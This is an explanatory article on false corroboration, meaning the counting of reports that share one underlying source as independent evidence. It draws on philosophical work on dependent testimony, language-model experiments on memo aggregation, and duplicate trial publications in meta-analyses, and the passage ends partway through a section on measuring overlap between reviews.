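# Hidden shared sources and false corroboration in AI-generated research findings

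## When a second report adds evidence

False corroboration is the mistake of counting several statements of a finding as separate support when they all go back to the same evidence. The mistake is much older than AI. Courts face it when witnesses have discussed their accounts with each other, and medical reviewers face it when one trial yields several papers. It has become more pressing because AI systems now search the scientific literature, summarise what they find and return a conclusion with a list of papers cited in support.

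Suppose such a system, a *literature agent*, is asked about a migraine drug and reports that three papers support it. The citations are accurate, and in each paper the patients on the drug had fewer migraines than the patients on placebo. But all three papers analyse the same trial. The first gives the main result, the second looks at a subgroup, and the third gives results from a later date. The reader believes the evidence comes from three groups of patients, when it comes from one. If many of those patients guessed which treatment they were getting, the resulting bias affects all three papers.

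*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) collects real cases of this kind. One concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The STRIVE trial (registration number NCT02456740) led to a main paper in 2017 and a further analysis in 2021. ARISE (NCT02483585) was a separate trial, with results published in 2018. An agent that lists all three papers has found only two trials.

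Here, a *report* is any statement of a finding, such as a paper, a news article, a summary or one AI model's answer. The *underlying source* is the trial, dataset or observation that the evidence originally came from. For example, STRIVE is the underlying source of two of the three erenumab papers. A report's *ancestry* is the chain of steps from the source to the report, which can be short (trial, paper) or long (trial, paper, review article, news story, chatbot answer). The *aggregator* is the person, formula or model that combines several reports into one judgment. *Corroboration* is the support that a further report adds beyond what earlier reports gave.

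Reports are *independent* when their errors are unrelated: once the truth is fixed, one report being wrong does not make another more likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the condition in symbols. Write A for the claim, and E₁ and E₂ for two reports that A is true. Then

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A)  and  P(E₂ | E₁, not-A) = P(E₂ | not-A).

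Two reports on a claim A are independent if, once you know whether A is true, the first report doesn't help you predict the second. Independent reports can still agree. The readings of two good thermometers in one room rise and fall together because both follow the temperature, but the thermometers are still independent if their errors are unrelated. *Dependence* is the degree to which reports tend to be wrong together, from none (independent reports) to complete (copies).

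### A worked example

Take a yes-or-no claim, that a drug works, and start at 50%. Each report is right 70% of the time, whichever way the truth lies. If the drug works, a favourable report turns up with probability 0.7; if it does not, a favourable report turns up with probability 0.3. The first number divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, here 7/3, and it measures how strongly one report favours the claim. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is then a single multiplication:

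odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. One favourable report multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving 7 to 3, or 70%. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, giving 49 to 9, or 84.5%.

But if the second report merely copies the first, it will be favourable whenever the first one is, whether or not the drug works. Its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, so it doesn't change the odds that the drug works.

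| Favourable reports | Odds if independent | Confidence if independent | Confidence if all are copies of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 84.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 92.7% | 70% |
| 10 | 4,784 to 1 | 99.98% | 70% |

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, uses the two-report case to prove a limit on what any aggregator can do. (In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many.) An aggregator that receives only two favourable reports has the same input whether the second is a copy or independent. The right answer is 70.0% if it is a copy and 84.5% if it is independent, so any fixed answer is off by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of the two cases. Reading the reports more carefully cannot close that gap, so the aggregator needs information about where they came from.

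Counting copies as independent reports leads to poorly calibrated confidence. *Calibrated confidence* matches accuracy, so about 80% of the claims someone holds at 80% confidence turn out to be true. An aggregator that treats ten copies as ten independent reports will assign claims 99.98% confidence, which implies about two errors in 10,000 claims, but it will make 3,000.

Bara also measured the effect with a small language model, which read invented memos about a company's quarterly revenue and estimated the total. A formula that assumed the estimates were independent pooled them and produced a 95% interval. When all the estimates came from one memo, the interval contained the true figure in 94.0% of cases with one estimate but only 26.3% with 32. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, the same formula reached 92.7%, matching a formula that accounted for the estimates' ancestry.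 The exact size of the drop is specific to one model and one artificial task, but the comparison isolates the shared memo as the cause, because the formula works well when the estimates are independent.

Agreement between independent reports is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. C. I. Lewis, whose 1946 discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, imagined "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". He argued that their agreement is impressive because a false witness has so many false stories to choose from. A yes-or-no claim, by contrast, has only one wrong answer. If a question has eleven equally likely answers, and reports are still right 70% of the time with their errors spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, one report still gives 70% confidence. A second independent report of the same answer raises that to 98.2%, compared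 with 84.5% in the yes-or-no case. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the same principle in its formula for an ideal reasoner, in which a reported value counts for more the less likely it is to arise as an error. An exact match on an unusual number is therefore very strong corroboration if the reports are independent, but copying would produce the same match, so it is a good reason to check whether they share a source before raising one's confidence.

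If each of several independent reports alone leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, all of them together leave it unchanged too. Erik Olsson proved this in 2002 for independence as defined above. Under that definition, his proof rules out the view of Laurence BonJour, another philosopher, that enough agreement among independent witnesses could establish a claim even if no single witness deserved any credence. In the worked example, a report that adds no evidence is right 50% of the time, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying a thousand of these ratios still gives 1.

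### Wording, ancestry, shared error and truth

Two reports may use similar wording, come from one source, tend to make the same errors, or make a true claim, and any one of these can occur without the other three. People who suspect that reports are repeating each other tend to look for repeated wording, but that alone doesn't show that the reports share a source.

Independent reports can easily end up with similar wording. Say two teams run separate trials of a drug that does nothing, and each gets a good result by chance. Both write that the treatment "was effective and well tolerated", because that is how people in the field write. Their sentences match and the claim is false, even though the trials share no patients and their errors are unrelated.

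Reports can also share a source without tending to err together, though this case is less familiar. Suppose two teams ask whether deaths from asthma fell last year, and both count from the same complete and accurate register. Any mistake is then a team's own counting error, and an error by one team doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Both could still err in the same direction and agree on something false. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) includes this limiting case in a set of artificial test problems, where three reports carry the same source label but err independently, and so should be given the weight of three full reports.

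Reports can also share an error without sharing an observation. By 2009 investigators in Austria, France and Germany had found the DNA of one unknown woman at 40 crime scenes and were hunting a serial killer. The DNA came from a worker at the factory that made their cotton swabs. The crimes were unrelated and each sample was a new observation, but the swabs were contaminated. Police in Bavaria, who bought swabs from a different factory, never found her DNA. Otherwise separate studies can share an error in the same way if they use the same faulty assay or leading questionnaire. Bara argues more generally that a record of separate sources cannot prove independence, since different datasets can sample the same population and separate sensors can pick up the same background noise.

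Two trials with different patients, different instruments and differently written papers can both be right, and then truth is the only one of the four present. Truth is also compatible with copying. Ten copies of a correct report are all correct, and a reader who counts them as ten independent reports reaches the right conclusion with far too much confidence. This error has no visible effect until the reader counts copies of a false claim the same way.

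Independence alone is not enough for corroboration. Krishna and colleagues also require a new study to apply to the claim and support it. One of their examples is the claim that olaparib, a cancer drug, works as a first-line maintenance treatment for ovarian cancer. A separate trial with a good result in patients whose cancer had already come back does not corroborate that claim, because it addresses a different question.

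### Two opposite errors

*Double counting* means giving dependent reports as much weight as independent ones. The opposite error is discarding reports that add evidence, usually by treating everything from one source as a single report.

Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a man who doubts what he reads in the newspaper and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy adds no evidence. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a study that weighs many overlapping signs of consciousness in animals and AI systems, adds a case in which the man buys two different newspapers that both based their story on one wire-service report. This is better evidence than two copies of one paper, but worse than two papers with their own reporters. An error in the wire report would reach both papers, but a mistake made in one newsroom would probably not appear in the other,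 so the second newspaper is still a useful check on that kind of mistake.

Shao and colleagues calculate the error from counting every report in full and the error from counting each source once. In their test problems, each report is right 65% of the time. Suppose three reports from one source are all favourable, and the correlation between one being correct and another being correct is 0.3. By exact calculation, their *effective number of reports*, meaning the number of independent reports that would carry as much information, is 1.7. Starting from 50%, the evidence warrants about 74% confidence. Counting all three in full gives 86%, twelve points too high, and counting the source once gives 65%, nine points too low. Counting each source once is exactly right only for copies, so it is hardly a safe default.

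Discarding a second report can lose new information, as the later erenumab paper shows. It uses the STRIVE data to test whether the drug prevents migraine attacks from starting, as well as reducing the number of days with migraine. Because it adds no second trial, it gives little evidence about whether STRIVE was sound, but it does add to what is known about the drug's effects. An aggregator loses more when it mistakes separate sources for one. If an agent merged STRIVE and ARISE because their abstracts look alike, then at the reliabilities in the worked example its confidence would stay at 70% when it should rise to 84.5%.

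### The stages of a literature agent

Literature agents differ in detail, but their work falls into five stages: search, rank, read, summarise and combine. In the search stage, the agent turns a question into queries and collects candidate papers. *OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that searches a store of 45 million papers, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) traces two newer research tools back to that system. The agent then ranks the candidates and keeps the most relevant. The system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) filters papers by comparing the question with each abstract, has a language model score the remaining papers for relevance, and keeps 15 to 25. Reading may cover the full text or, in the same system's fast mode, only titles, abstracts and citation data. Next, the agent summarises each paper's findings in a short record. In the combining stage, *ResearchPilot* (2026)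 passes all these records to another component, which writes up points of consensus, contradictions and open gaps. Some agents repeat stages, as when OpenScholar's model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and searches again. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that a mistake in the literature review passes unnoticed into whatever researchers or later agents build on it.

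Some agents remove duplicates after searching. ResearchPilot and *Medea*, an agent for drug discovery, compare titles and DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to papers. This catches a paper that turned up in two databases. The two STRIVE papers have different titles and DOIs, so both would pass the check and count as two papers when the agent looks for consensus.

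## How much a report from a shared source is worth

Well before AI systems produced dependent reports, philosophers were arguing about whether someone who cannot judge a matter should side with ten experts who hold a view over three who reject it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave an answer that later writers have mostly either defended or attacked. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is therefore exactly as reliable as the guru, but learning that a thousand followers agree gives an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone.

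Suppose a trial paper reports that a migraine drug works, and papers of this kind are right 70% of the time. A reader who starts at 50% and sees only the paper should be 70% confident. The reader then finds a review article that endorses the drug and cites nothing except that paper. Write A for the claim that the drug works, E₁ for the favourable paper and E₂ for the favourable review. Goldman's proof splits the likelihood ratio of the two reports together into two factors:

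P(E₁, E₂ | A) / P(E₁, E₂ | not-A) = [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not-A)] × [P(E₂ | E₁, A) / P(E₂ | E₁, not-A)].

The paper contributes the factor 7/3. The review contributes only the last factor, which compares how often the reviewer endorses a favourable paper when the drug works and when it doesn't. If the reviewer endorses every favourable paper, the factor is 1/1. If the reviewer endorses 80% of them but picks without regard to whether they are right, it is 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. In both cases, confidence stays at 70%. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

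For the review to count, the reviewer must be less likely to endorse a favourable paper that is wrong than one that is right. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The reviewer may have evidence that doesn't come from the paper, such as a separate experiment. Or the reviewer may start from the paper, think of objections it doesn't consider, and endorse it only after answering them. Full independence isn't necessary, but Goldman thinks a reader needs some reason to believe in at least partial independence before giving weight to the number of people who agree. The views of a few reliable people who think for themselves can outweigh those of a larger group who don't.

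### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle, saying that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and similar examples are unconvincing. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate by Alves and Posselt, explains the objection. Goldman assumes that once a reader knows the expert's opinion, a follower's agreement does not change the reader's confidence. But readers are often unsure how good an expert is, and people may follow an expert because they know the expert's record. Coady's example is a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust. These people may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, in which case their trust is evidence about the forecaster, and so about tomorrow's weather.

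This can make a large difference in the migraine example. Say half of all trial papers come from careful groups, which are right 90% of the time, and half from careless groups, which are right 50% of the time. The average is still 70%, and the reader can't tell the groups apart. The reviewer can't assess the data either, but knows the groups, and endorses 80% of the favourable papers from careful groups and 20% of those from careless ones. If the drug works, the probability of a favourable paper followed by an endorsement is

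0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If the drug doesn't work, the same calculation gives 0.09. The odds are 41 to 9, so the reader should now be 82% confident that the drug works. The reviewer has raised the reader's confidence by twelve percentage points without looking at any patient's data.

Coady is right about cases like this, but they don't refute Goldman's equation. Given what the reader knows, the reviewer is more likely to endorse a favourable paper if the drug works (59%) than if it doesn't (30%), because correct papers come more often from careful groups. The last factor is therefore about 2, and it was a mistake to infer that it must be 1 because the reviewer relied entirely on the paper.

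This kind of endorsement also can't raise the reader's confidence in the result above 90%. Once enough good judges have vouched for the group, the reader knows that it is careful, but careful groups are still wrong 10% of the time.

Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that the value of a follower's agreement depends on how he relies on his source. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents her objection through a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer and Anna gives a different one. Lackey calls Chad's reliance *autonomous* if he assesses Beth's reliability, watches for reasons to doubt her and compares her answer with what he already believes. His agreement then counts for something, she argues, even if his belief rests completely on hers. If he merely parrots Beth, his agreement adds nothing because, she says, he is irrational and so not Beth's equal as a judge of the question. She therefore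 sees no need for a general principle that dependent opinions don't count.

Barnett agrees with Lackey about most of the cases but keeps the principle. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes, his agreement is evidence. A reviewer who did the same would endorse every correct favourable paper and half of the incorrect ones, which makes the last factor 2 and brings the reader's confidence to 82%. But if Chad always double-checks and never changes an answer, his checking provides no evidence to anyone who knows this about him. For Barnett, Chad's opinion is completely dependent on Beth's, and adds nothing to it, if someone who knew how he works could have been certain beforehand that he would end up agreeing with her.

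The test also applies to a follower who vets the source and then copies it. When Chad copies Beth's answer after vetting her, his agreement is a sign that he found her reliable. That should raise the reader's confidence in the answer, unless the reader already knows that Chad trusts her, in which case the copying adds nothing. His good opinion of Beth would be just as informative if he had missed the exam.

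In Barnett's best case against Lackey, everyone is rational and works alone. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people judge by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. Dawn says a certain chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should be 50% confident, because one of two equally good methods has failed and the number of people using each is irrelevant. Lackey can't explain this result by copying, since nobody copied. In the migraine example, a thousand analysts might each download the trial's data and run the same standard test correctly. They would all get the same answer, and the reader should stay 70% confident.

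Random disagreement doesn't make a follower more informative. Barnett imagines Chad rolling a die, copying Beth's answer on one to five and writing the opposite on a six. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but someone who has seen Beth's answer learns only about the die from Chad's. A report can also be more reliable than any of its sources and still add nothing for someone who already has them all. A person who asks three friends and adopts the majority answer may well be more reliable than each friend, but doesn't help someone who has already heard all three. Similarly, a review article that gives the majority verdict of three trials adds nothing for a reader who has already counted those trials.

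A reader who knows that a review cites only one paper therefore doesn't know what the review is worth. It could be worth nothing or, in the examples above, as much as twelve points. To judge its worth, the reader has to find out what the reviewer would have done with a bad paper.

### Which errors a further report rules out

Dependence can even make agreement more valuable. Barnett considers two students who are each right five times in six. If their errors are independent, they are right 96% of the time when they agree. If they have complementary strengths and never get the same question wrong, they are right every time they agree. Their errors are dependent in this second case because whenever one student is wrong, the other is right.

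A similar issue arises in science when researchers try to confirm a result by obtaining it in several different ways, and need to know what kind of difference matters. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* argues that the usual formal definitions, which all rely on some form of probabilistic independence, fail to capture it. His later *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* proposes instead that a further detection of a result is valuable if it can tell the favoured explanation apart from a rival that earlier detections left open.

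The favourable migraine paper might have several explanations. Say the reader thinks it 70% likely that the drug works, 20% likely that patients guessed which treatment they were on and reported what they expected, and 10% likely that the analysis program had a bug. To keep the arithmetic simple, ignore chance and assume that a new study always exposes a problem it is able to expose. Three further studies are possible, and each turns out favourable:

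| Further study | What it rules out | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same data, analysed with a new program | The bug | 70/90, or 78% |
| New patients and a new program, but a placebo that patients can recognise | The bug | 70/90, or 78% |
| New patients and a placebo that imitates the side effects, but the old program | The guessing | 70/80, or 87.5% |

The re-analysis and the second trial are worth the same here because both leave the same rival explanation possible, even though the re-analysis uses the same patients as the first paper and the second trial uses none of them. The most valuable study reuses the old program. If we ranked the studies by counting separate groups of patients, we would place the re-analysis too low and treat the two new trials as equals.

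Schupbach's account is compatible with Goldman's equation, at least in this example, and helps to explain where the last factor comes from. If the drug doesn't work, there are still several ways a favourable paper could have been produced, and a new report is valuable to the extent that it would have exposed the more likely ones. This test is often easier to apply than a correlation, which a reader may be unable to estimate, but it requires the reader to think of the rival explanations. Investigators who had never considered contaminated swabs would have taken every new crime scene as further evidence of a single killer.

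### Why many readings of one source reach a ceiling

Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if jurors are each right more than half the time and err independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this independence requires the state of the world, such as the defendant's guilt, to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is instead the shared body of evidence, because jurors base their votes on it and don't observe the crime themselves.

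A panel of people reading the migraine trial is in the same situation. Suppose the trial points the right way with probability 70%, and each panel member independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. One member is then right about the drug 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A majority of eleven is right 69.5% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 70% of the time. A larger panel is more likely to read the trial correctly, but if the trial is misleading, a correct reading leads the majority to the wrong answer about the drug. If 101 members were each right about the drug 62% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

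Bara calculates how quickly a group approaches such a ceiling when the reports estimate a quantity. Suppose the source is a company memo whose revenue figure has an error with variance s². Variance is the average squared distance of an error from its mean. Each reader adds a reading error with variance n², unrelated to the other readers' errors. The variance of a single report is s² + n².

Now average m reports of the same memo. The memo's own error is in every one of them, so averaging leaves it untouched. The reading errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to n²/m. *Precision*, which is one divided by the variance, measures how much information an estimate carries, and for the m reports together it is

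1 / (s² + n²/m).

As m grows, n²/m shrinks towards zero and the precision approaches, but never exceeds, 1/s², the precision of someone who reads the memo perfectly. Bara also proves, without relying on this model, that reports generated solely from one source cannot together contain more information about the truth than the source does.

The effective number of reports follows from a comparison with independent ones. Precisions of independent reports add up, so k independent reports, each with its own source, have precision k/(s² + n²). Setting this equal to the precision above and solving for k gives

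k = (s² + n²) / (s² + n²/m).

Let r be the share of a single report's variance that comes from the source, s²/(s² + n²). This is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by s² + n² gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/m), which is the same as

effective number = m / (1 + r(m − 1)).

If m reports have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth m / (1 + r(m − 1)) independent reports. This effective number is m when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1, because the reports are then copies. For any r in between, it rises with m towards a ceiling of 1/r. Ten reports with r = 0.33 are worth 10 / (1 + 0.33 × 9), or about 2.5, independent reports, and the ceiling is about 3. The second report adds 0.5 of an independent report, but the tenth adds less than 0.05. Survey statisticians have used the same formula since at least the 1960s, because people interviewed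 in one neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

So far we have assumed that the readers' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful when every reader is a copy of the same AI model. Let g be the correlation between two readers' reading errors. All the readers then share a part of the reading error that has variance g × n², and averaging can't remove it, just as it can't remove the memo's error. The ceiling on precision falls from 1/s² to 1/(s² + g × n²). In the formula for the effective number, r becomes (s² + g × n²)/(s² + n²).

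Bara measured g at 0.719 for one small language model, in an experiment where r was 0.33. With those values, the reading errors that the copies share lower the ceiling from about three reports to little more than one:

| Reports from one source | Effective number if reading errors are unrelated | Effective number if they are correlated at 0.719 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
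| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.52 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| No limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

The formula is exact only when errors are normally distributed, all reports are equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated. For the three yes-or-no reports of Shao and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.3, it gives an effective number of 1.9, while the exact calculation gives 1.7. The approximation is close enough for many purposes, but the higher number can lead to overconfidence.

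A language model's report may also have more than one source. Bara points out that a model told only to paraphrase a document might correct a mistake in it using something learned in training. The paraphrase would then contain information that the document didn't, so the document's error would no longer limit how much the paraphrase is worth.

### Why the reports alone are not enough

An aggregator can use these formulas only if it knows which reports share a source and how strongly their errors are related. It can't always work this out from the reports themselves. The gap of at least seven points described earlier comes from a short proof by Bara, which assumes the aggregator knows exactly how reliable each report is.

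Suppose a yes-or-no claim has a 50% chance of being true before either of two reports on it arrives, and each report is right with probability p, where p is strictly between 0.5 and 1.

1. Suppose the second report copies the first. Two favourable reports are then worth as much as one, and the correct confidence is p.
2. Suppose instead that the reports are independent. Both are favourable with probability p² if the claim is true and (1 − p)² if it is false, so the correct confidence is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). This is always higher than p.
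3. An aggregator that sees only the reports receives the same input in both cases, namely two favourable reports. A fixed rule must therefore give the same answer, q, in both.
4. No single number can equal two different numbers. The best compromise is halfway between them, so in at least one case q is wrong by half the distance or more.

With p = 0.7, half the distance between 70% and 84.5% is the 7.2 points given earlier. Answering at random doesn't reduce this error, because any answer's distances from 70% and 84.5% add up to at least 14.5 points. The average error in one of the cases is therefore still at least 7.2 points.

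For two reports, the unavoidable error peaks at about 7.5 points, when each report is right 74% of the time, and falls to 4.4 points when each is right 90% of the time. The error grows with the number of reports. For ten favourable reports at 70% reliability, it is about 15 points, because the correct answer is 70% if they all share one source and 99.98% if they are independent.

An aggregator can still be well calibrated on average if it is given the proportion of pairs that are copies. When half of all such pairs are copies and half are independent, Bayes' rule gives 75% confidence after two favourable reports, and about 75% of claims held at that confidence will be true. That figure is five points too high for each copied pair and nine points too low for each independent pair. The proof rules out a rule that is correct for both kinds of pair. The wording of reports can also be a useful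 clue to copying, as Bara accepts, but it is not a reliable test in every case.

### Bara's experiments with a language model

Bara's tests with invented memos about company revenue used more than 20,000 calls to a small, Haiku-class language model. A memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to calculate these revenues and add them up. True totals were centred on 500, and the total implied by each memo was typically off by about 50. Because the companies were fictional, the model couldn't have learned their revenue in training. As a check, Bara gave it only the company names, and its guesses were about five times further off than always answering with the average.

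In the first experiment, on 300 companies, coverage (the share of 95% intervals that contained the true revenue) fell to 26.3% with 32 reports based on one memo. The typical error was then about 5.5 times what the formula implied under its assumption of independence. Each added report narrowed the formula's intervals but barely improved the estimates.

Bara then held the number of reports at 16 and varied how many memos they came from. When all 16 came from one memo, 40.0% of the intervals from the independence formula contained the truth, compared with 86.0% for a formula that accounted for which reports shared a memo. The gap narrowed as the number of memos rose and closed when every report had its own memo.

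Knowing which reports shared a memo was still not quite enough. In the first experiment, the formula that allowed for shared memos fell from 94.0% to 85.0% as reports accumulated. It assumed that the model made an independent error each time it read a memo. If so, averaging 32 readings should have cut the typical error from about 87 to 52, but it actually fell from 96 to 87. The model made much the same mistake each time it read a given memo, and Bara traced many of its errors to poor arithmetic rather than to unclear memos.

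Bara estimated the correlation of 0.719 from 100 other companies and put it into the formula for reading errors that are partly shared. Coverage then stayed between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. He tried this correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail, and describes it as exploratory. But none of its numbers came from the companies he tested it on, and when he calculated the correlation separately for those companies, it was similar, at 0.703.

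Like the size of the drop in coverage, this value is specific to one small model and one artificial task. Bara considered a larger model but left it out because he couldn't set the randomness of its answers and so couldn't get the repeated samples he needed. A model that never made arithmetic mistakes would have almost no reading error to share. Repeating it would still add almost nothing, but that would be because its first reading had already extracted everything in the memo.

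The last experiment tested whether software could tell from the reports' text which ones came from the same memo. The software converted each report's explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, grouped explanations whose numbers were close together, and counted each group as one source. Bara gave it sets of four reports that came from either one memo or four different memos, with explanations worded either similarly or differently, in all four combinations. To control the wording, a program replaced each explanation with stock text after the model had made its estimate, so the change couldn't affect the estimates. Bara had first asked the model itself to write in different styles, but dropped that version because the style affected how accurately the model read the memos.

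Across 200 companies, changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while increasing the number of memos from one to four raised it by 0.040, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When four reports on one memo were worded differently, the method tended to count them as separate sources, and the coverage of its intervals fell by 12.5 percentage points even though the estimates were identical.

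Adjusting how close two explanations had to be before the method grouped them didn't solve the problem. At a setting chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the method wrongly grouped 62.2% of pairs from different memos when the wording was similar, and wrongly separated 84.6% of pairs from the same memo when the wording differed. No setting brought both error rates below 84.6%.

Bara designed this test so that wording and ancestry would conflict, and the stock text removed any trace of the particular memo from the explanations. Reports in ordinary use may keep such traces, like an unusual figure or a distinctive mistake, and they often come with citations or trial numbers that can help identify shared sources. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often text comparison fails in practice. It does show that text comparison can fail badly when two summaries of one document are written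 in different styles, and a language model can easily produce such summaries.

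## One study, several papers

Papers from one trial can differ far more than two summaries of one memo. They may have different authors, titles and even numbers of patients. Most exist for good reasons. The investigators publish the main result, follow the patients for another year and publish again. They write up a subgroup, such as patients over 65, or an outcome that didn't fit in the first paper. Later someone pools the trial with several others, which adds another paper to the list in favour of the drug, although every patient in it was already in an earlier paper.

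Sometimes, though, researchers publish a trial twice without telling the reader. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* describes a trial of a diet for acne that appeared in two papers, neither of which referred to the other. A third paper analysed a subgroup of the same patients. The duplication also distorted a *meta-analysis*, a study that statistically pools the results of earlier ones.

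### The ondansetron trials

Anaesthetists often give ondansetron, a drug against nausea and vomiting, around surgery. While reviewing it in the 1990s, a group in Oxford noticed that one large trial had appeared in three different papers. *Impact of covert duplicate publication on meta-analysis* (Tramèr, Reynolds and colleagues, 1997) measured how common this was and how much it mattered. The researchers searched three databases, went through reference lists and journals by hand, and checked their results against the manufacturer's list of trials. They counted a paper as a duplicate if it cross-referenced another paper on the same data, if the authors or the manufacturer confirmed the duplication, or if the data matched.

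The search found 84 papers on randomised trials, reporting a total of 11,980 patients who received ondansetron. Nine trials accounted for 23 of those papers, so 14 were duplicates, and these contained 28% of the ondansetron patients. The true number of patients was 8,645, so adding up the papers would have overstated it by 39%.

To see how this affected the estimated benefit, Tramèr and colleagues took the comparison with the most duplication, a 4 mg intravenous dose against placebo. They measured benefit by the *number needed to treat*, which is how many patients must receive the drug to prevent vomiting in one who would have vomited on placebo, so a lower number means a more effective drug.

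| Papers pooled | Number needed to treat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 trials published once | 9.5 | 6.9 to 15 |
| 3 trials published repeatedly, original papers only | 3.9 | 3.3 to 4.8 |
| All 19 original papers | 6.4 | 5.3 to 7.9 |
| The 19 originals and 6 duplicates | 4.9 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

The six duplicates moved the estimate from 6.4 to 4.9, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a 23% overestimate of the drug's efficacy. They also narrowed the interval, as we'd expect from counting patients twice. The estimate became more favorable because the trials with the best results were the ones republished. Duplicates of a typical trial would have left it roughly unchanged.

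An aggregator that knew only that some of the 25 papers overlapped could widen its interval, but the interval would still be centred on 4.9. To correct the estimate to 6.4, it would have to know which papers repeat which trials.

The duplicates were hard to identify. Four pairs had no author in common. The investigators in one multicentre trial published parts of it in four further papers. Three of these named a different anaesthetic from the main paper, and one described an extra treatment group. Other duplicates gave different numbers of patients or appeared in another language. None of the 23 papers clearly cross-referenced an earlier publication of the same data. The manufacturer's list included nearly all of them but didn't separate originals from duplicates, and the investigators in two trials never replied to questions.

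Duplication is probably worse for ondansetron than for most drugs, since the group chose to study it after coming across a trial that had been published three times. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found duplicates in 6.9% of meta-analyses by Korean authors, but only six cases of duplication among the 1,194 articles that those meta-analyses used. There was enough data to recalculate two of the affected meta-analyses. Duplication had raised the average effect by about 7% in one and left it unchanged in the other.

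### Counting studies instead of papers

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes the standard handbook for *systematic reviews*, which search for all the studies on a question by a stated method. The handbook's chapter *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024) requires reviewers to collate all the reports of a study, so that the study is the unit of interest and each report is only a source of information about it.

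Reviewers link reports of the same study by comparing trial registration numbers, authors, sponsors, grant numbers, hospitals, doses, dates, and the number and baseline characteristics of participants. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* adds matching eligibility criteria and shared treatment protocols. No single clue is enough, since some of the ondansetron papers reported the same trial but had no author in common. Software can now do some of the linking, but where doubt remains, Li and colleagues tell reviewers to write to the investigators or sponsors.

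The same rule guards against the opposite error. Reviewers must not throw away the secondary reports, because these may hold details of the trial's design and conduct that the main paper leaves out. They choose one report as the source of each result, and have to justify the choice. What they do with the rest depends on what it adds:

| Kind of paper | What it adds | Usual treatment in a meta-analysis |
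|---|---|---|
| Longer follow-up | A later result in the same patients | One result per trial at each time point |
| Subgroup analysis | The effect in some of the same patients | Kept out of the main average, used for questions about the subgroup |
| Second outcome | Another measurement of the same patients | A separate average, or a model that allows for the correlation |
| Pooled analysis of several trials | Often no new patients | Used in place of the separate trials, or split back into them |
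| Covert duplicate | Usually nothing | Merged with the original |
| Another team's analysis of a public dataset | A different method applied to the same people | One result per dataset for each question |

An agent that followed this rule would count the three erenumab papers as two trials and still read all three. Researchers have begun to test whether language models do this.

### When reviews share their studies

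Linking reports solves the problem within one review, but it returns when someone combines several reviews into what researchers call an *overview*. Five reviews of the same treatment may rest on barely more trials than any one of them. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues examined 60 overviews and found that only 32 mentioned overlap (*Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, 2014). Reporting had hardly improved by early 2023. Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues found that 44% of 193 overviews from that period never mentioned overlap (*Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, 2025).

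Pieper and colleagues proposed a measure, the *corrected covered area* (CCA). Draw a grid with one row for each distinct study and one column for each review, and put a tick wherever a review includes a study. Let r be the number of distinct studies, c the number of reviews and N the total number of ticks. Then

CCA = (N − r) / (rc − r).

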